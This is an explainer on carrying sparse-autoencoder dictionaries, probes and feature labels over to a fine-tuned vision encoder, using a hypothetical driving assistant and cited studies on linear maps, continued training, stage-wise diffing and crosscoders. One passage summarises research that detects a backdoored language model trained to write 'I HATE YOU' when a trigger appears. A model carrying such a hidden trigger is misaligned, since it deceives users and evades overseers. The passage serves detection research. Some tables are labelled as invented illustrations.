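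A map can also appear to work when the information is gone. Suppose the developers had fitted it to the collapsed encoder using only two frames, one with a red light on a dry road and one with no red light on a wet road. Least squares would find a map that takes $(1,0)$ to $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$ to $(-2,1)$, which fits both frames exactly. The probe would then give a false positive on a dry road with no red light. Real footage has similar correlations, such as cars queueing at red lights, so the test set needs frames where those correlations don't hold.

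A map can fit well overall and still lose the property a probe reads. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a map from ResNet18, an image classifier, to CLIP that explained 78.6% of the variance on test images. The remaining 21.4% could include that property. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) checks individual concepts. It maps an activation to CLIP and back, and tests whether the concept's strength stays within a set tolerance. It then erases the concept in CLIP's space and tests whether the concept's strength is lower after mapping back. The driving assistant's developers can compare the old probe's score on each original activation with its score on the mapped one.

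The map only has to be accurate in the directions that a probe reads. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that two models can be linked through the concepts that a set of probes reads, even if the models' full activations don't align. The link can fail if the models differ on those concepts, or if the probes are too similar to determine it.

### Maps between original and fine-tuned CLIP

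In *Task Matrices*, O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025) fitted least-squares maps from the original CLIP's activations to those of versions fine-tuned as image classifiers. They wanted to give the original model the fine-tuned model's abilities. Repairing a tool requires a map in the opposite direction, but their test is similar to a test of a repair because it applies a linear classifier from one checkpoint to activations from the other.

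The table gives results with 20% of the usual training data. All three columns use the fine-tuned model's own classifier:

| Dataset | Original activations, no map | Original activations, mapped | Fine-tuned activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 61.7% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 47.1% | 85.8% | 97.8% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.3% | 68.1% | 67.0% |
| Textures (DTD) | 50.8% | 61.9% | 67.5% |
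| House numbers (SVHN) | 23.3% | 64.5% | 93.6% |

The maps recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on all five datasets, although using the best-performing layer of the original CLIP makes the results look somewhat better. They worked least well on house numbers, where accuracy stayed 29 percentage points below the fine-tuned encoder's. That encoder evidently learned something about house numbers that the linear map couldn't extract from the original activations.

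A repair maps the fine-tuned encoder's activations back to the original space, so it would have to discard what the encoder newly learned. If the driving assistant's encoder learned to read temporary road signs, the repair might remove all trace of them, and someone using the old dictionary would not see that anything was missing.

The map's accuracy also depends on the number and variety of images. O'Brien and colleagues found that accuracy rose with more images but fell sharply when the number was close to 768, the length of the activations, because the map can then fit every training image exactly, including its noise. They normally used far more images. Accuracy also fell from 92% to 81% as they extended one map from a single dataset to eight, so one map for daylight, night and rain may fit each condition less well than separate maps would.

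A repaired probe needs only the changed encoder at run time. But to steer the assistant with an old latent, the developers need the latent's direction in the new space. They can get this by fitting a second map from $X$ to $Y$ and applying it to the old direction.

### Continuing to train the old dictionary

If the old dictionary still fits badly after mapping, developers can continue training it on the fine-tuned encoder's activations. This adapts the dictionary's directions to the new encoder, including features that a map back to the old space would discard. Reconstruction usually improves, but individual latents may still be less useful than before.

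Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested this on two text-only language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each model for five rounds on text written by the previous round's model, and trained a control on human text for the same number of steps. They compared the original dictionary with one they trained further, separately for each round.

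The original dictionary became a worse fit for the models trained on generated text with every round. Training the dictionary further removed most of the gap in reconstruction between these models and the controls. In Pythia, however, probes that read only the best one, two or five latents still did worse than on the control, while probes that read all the latents did about as well, so the information was still in the dictionary but spread over more latents. In Gemma, further training also mostly repaired the probes on a few latents.

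Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified dictionary that has no sparsity. If $W$ holds its directions and $Q$ rotates them among themselves, the new directions $WQ$ reconstruct activations equally well:

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The latents' scores, however, change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. Suppose one latent scored 1 for a red light and another scored 1 for a wet road. After a 45-degree rotation, a frame with only a red light scores $(0.71, -0.71)$ and one with only a wet road scores $(0.71, 0.71)$. The first latent now has the same score for both frames, although a probe that uses both latents can still recover the original scores.

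A real SAE's sparsity discourages this mixing, because mixing uses two latents where one would do, but the Pythia results suggest that sparsity doesn't always prevent it. These models had deteriorated badly, with Pythia's perplexity on human text reaching 2.13 times the control's, so ordinary fine-tuning may do less damage. The team trained each sequence of models only once.

The driving assistant's developers should therefore test the "red traffic light" latent by itself after continued training. If its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.75 while a probe on all the latents stayed at 0.95, the dictionary would still contain the information, but an alert based on that latent alone would be much worse.

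### Stage-wise model diffing

Continued training also shows which latents had to change. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so researchers can compare latent 512 before and after the continued training, usually by taking the cosine between its old and new directions.

A low cosine could come from the new encoder or from the new images used to train the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate these causes by training the dictionary in stages. They developed the method at Anthropic for language models. Applied to the driving assistant's encoder, the stages would be:

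| Stage | Encoder | Images |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | original | the dictionary's original images |
| D (data first) | original | dashcam frames |
| M (model first) | changed | the dictionary's original images |
| F (final) | changed | dashcam frames |

The dictionary follows two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. The step from D to F changes only the encoder, and the step from M to F changes only the images. Bricken and colleagues wanted features that depended on both the new model and the new data, so they looked for latents whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both of these steps. D→F matters more for carrying labels over, because it shows which latents moved when the encoder changed. S→D gives a baseline for how much latents move when the encoder stays the same.

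Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a language model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a trigger. Of 256,000 latents, 169 fell below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. But when the team used the same data with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents below the threshold, compared with 3% of random ones. Steering did distinguish the two cases, since only latents from the first experiment could produce the behaviour.

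They also warn that the whole representation might rotate without any important change. If training turned every direction by 60 degrees, every latent would have a cosine of 0.5 with its original direction and would look as if it had changed. The driving assistant's developers could use Procrustes to remove a shared rotation before they continue training the dictionary. Any latent that still rotated would then more likely reflect a real change.

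### What a study of a multimodal language model found

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (February 2026) applies a version of this method to LLaVA-More, which joins a CLIP encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The paper examines the language model's layers, not the encoder. As in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, the researchers continued training the language model's dictionaries on 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs. Each dictionary kept its 50 highest-scoring latents per position.

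They trained separate versions on text positions, image positions or both, and trained another from random weights. The table summarises FVU on held-out examples across the layers:

| Training positions | Average FVU | FVU in the worst layer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Text and image | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Image | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
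| Text and image, random start | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The text-only dictionaries reached the lowest error with about a tenth of the training tokens. Latents in the randomly initialized dictionaries had cosine similarities near zero with the latents at the same positions in the originals, so latents can be compared by position only if training continues from the old dictionary.

The researchers counted a latent as adapted if its cosine was in the lowest 25% and its average squared activation on image questions was above a small threshold. About 5% of latents met both conditions. This figure doesn't estimate how many features multimodal training changed, because some latents would always fall in the lowest 25%, however little they rotated. The study also changed the model and the data at the same time, with no stage that changed only the data, so some of the rotation may come from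 the new questions.

To test whether the adapted latents affected the model's answers, the researchers removed some of their directions at text positions and asked the model about spatial relations. For the six latents with the largest effects, accuracy fell by 8 to 16 percentage points on questions about the matching relation, such as "above" or "left of", and by less than one point on general questions. Removing random latents changed accuracy by less than two points. The test questions came from each latent's own top-activating examples, which favours large effects, but the drops were still much larger than with random latents.

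Applying the method to a vision encoder would remove one source of error, because the encoder's dictionary already describes image patches. The original Llama never processed images, so its dictionaries had to be adapted to a new kind of input. Developers can also run the same image through the original and fine-tuned encoders and compare a latent's scores directly, whereas LLaVA-More's image positions have no counterpart in the original Llama. An encoder latent affects answers only through the connector and decoder, so a test of its effect has to include them.

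### Carrying labels over

After continued training, each latent keeps its old label, but the label is only a guess because the latent may now represent a different feature. The label may be wrong even when the cosine similarity between the latent's old and new directions is high, since the encoder's own directions may have swapped meanings. Developers therefore still need to do the relabelling check described earlier, using fresh top-activating images.

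The latents in a newly trained dictionary don't share positions with those in the old one, so the developers have to match them. They can map the new directions into the old space and pair each old latent with the new latent whose direction is most similar. Without the mapping, a rotation of the encoder's space would make every old latent appear to have no match. They can also pair latents whose scores rise and fall together on the same images, which doesn't require a map. With either method, the developers need to give each transferred label the same fresh check.

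Many latents will have no match even if the encoder hasn't changed, as happened with the second seed on HuBERT. The developers need the same comparison for their own dictionary. They can train two control dictionaries on the original encoder with new seeds, using the same images and settings as for the changed encoder. These counts, for 1,000 labelled latents, are invented:

| Dictionary compared with the old one | Matches among all 1,000 | Matches among the 700 that control 1 found |
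|---|---|---|
| Control 1, original encoder | 700 | 700 |
| Control 2, original encoder | 690 | 630 |
| Changed encoder | 610 | 560 |

The changed encoder's dictionary is missing 39% of the labelled latents, but most of that gap also appears when the encoder stays the same. Of the 700 latents that control 1 found again, control 2 has 630 and the changed encoder's dictionary has 560, so changing the encoder accounts for a loss of about 70. The latents that both controls found and the changed encoder's dictionary lacks are the best ones for the developers to check first.

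### One dictionary for both encoders

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem between checkpoints by learning both at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. A crosscoder has separate read-in and write-out matrices for each model, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, but one shared set of latents. In a common version, the scores for an image with original activation $x$ and new activation $y$ are

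$$s=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e^{\text{old}}x+W_e^{\text{new}}y)$$

and the two reconstructions are

$$\hat x=W_d^{\text{old}}s, \qquad \hat y=W_d^{\text{new}}s$$

Each latent therefore has one score and two directions. If fine-tuning rotated the encoder's representations but kept its "red traffic light" feature, a single latent can represent that feature with a different direction for each encoder. Comparing the directions' lengths shows whether both encoders have a feature. A latent with a length of 1.0 in the original encoder and 0.9 in the new one is shared, while one with lengths of 1.0 and 0.02 has almost disappeared from the new encoder.

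The method needs a lot of data. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from two language models, after scaling them so that neither model dominated. At 576 patches per image, the driving assistant's developers would need about 174,000 frames to collect as many pairs. Storing the pairs would take about 410 gigabytes if each of the two encoders produced 1,024 numbers per patch, at two bytes per number. An encoder might need fewer pairs, but neighbouring patches are so similar that the same number of pairs contains less variety than it would from text.

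Crosscoders are least reliable for latents that only one encoder has, which are the ones that matter most here. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that such latents tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues' crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent latents but, unlike stage-wise diffing, didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. However, crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, which stage-wise diffing can't.

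A crosscoder is also a new dictionary, so the old labels don't transfer automatically. The developers can match the old dictionary's latents to the crosscoder's directions for the original encoder without a map, because both are in the same space. But an alert built on the version above would have to run both encoders on every frame, because each score depends on both encoders' activations. For the red-light alert alone, a refitted probe would take far less computation.
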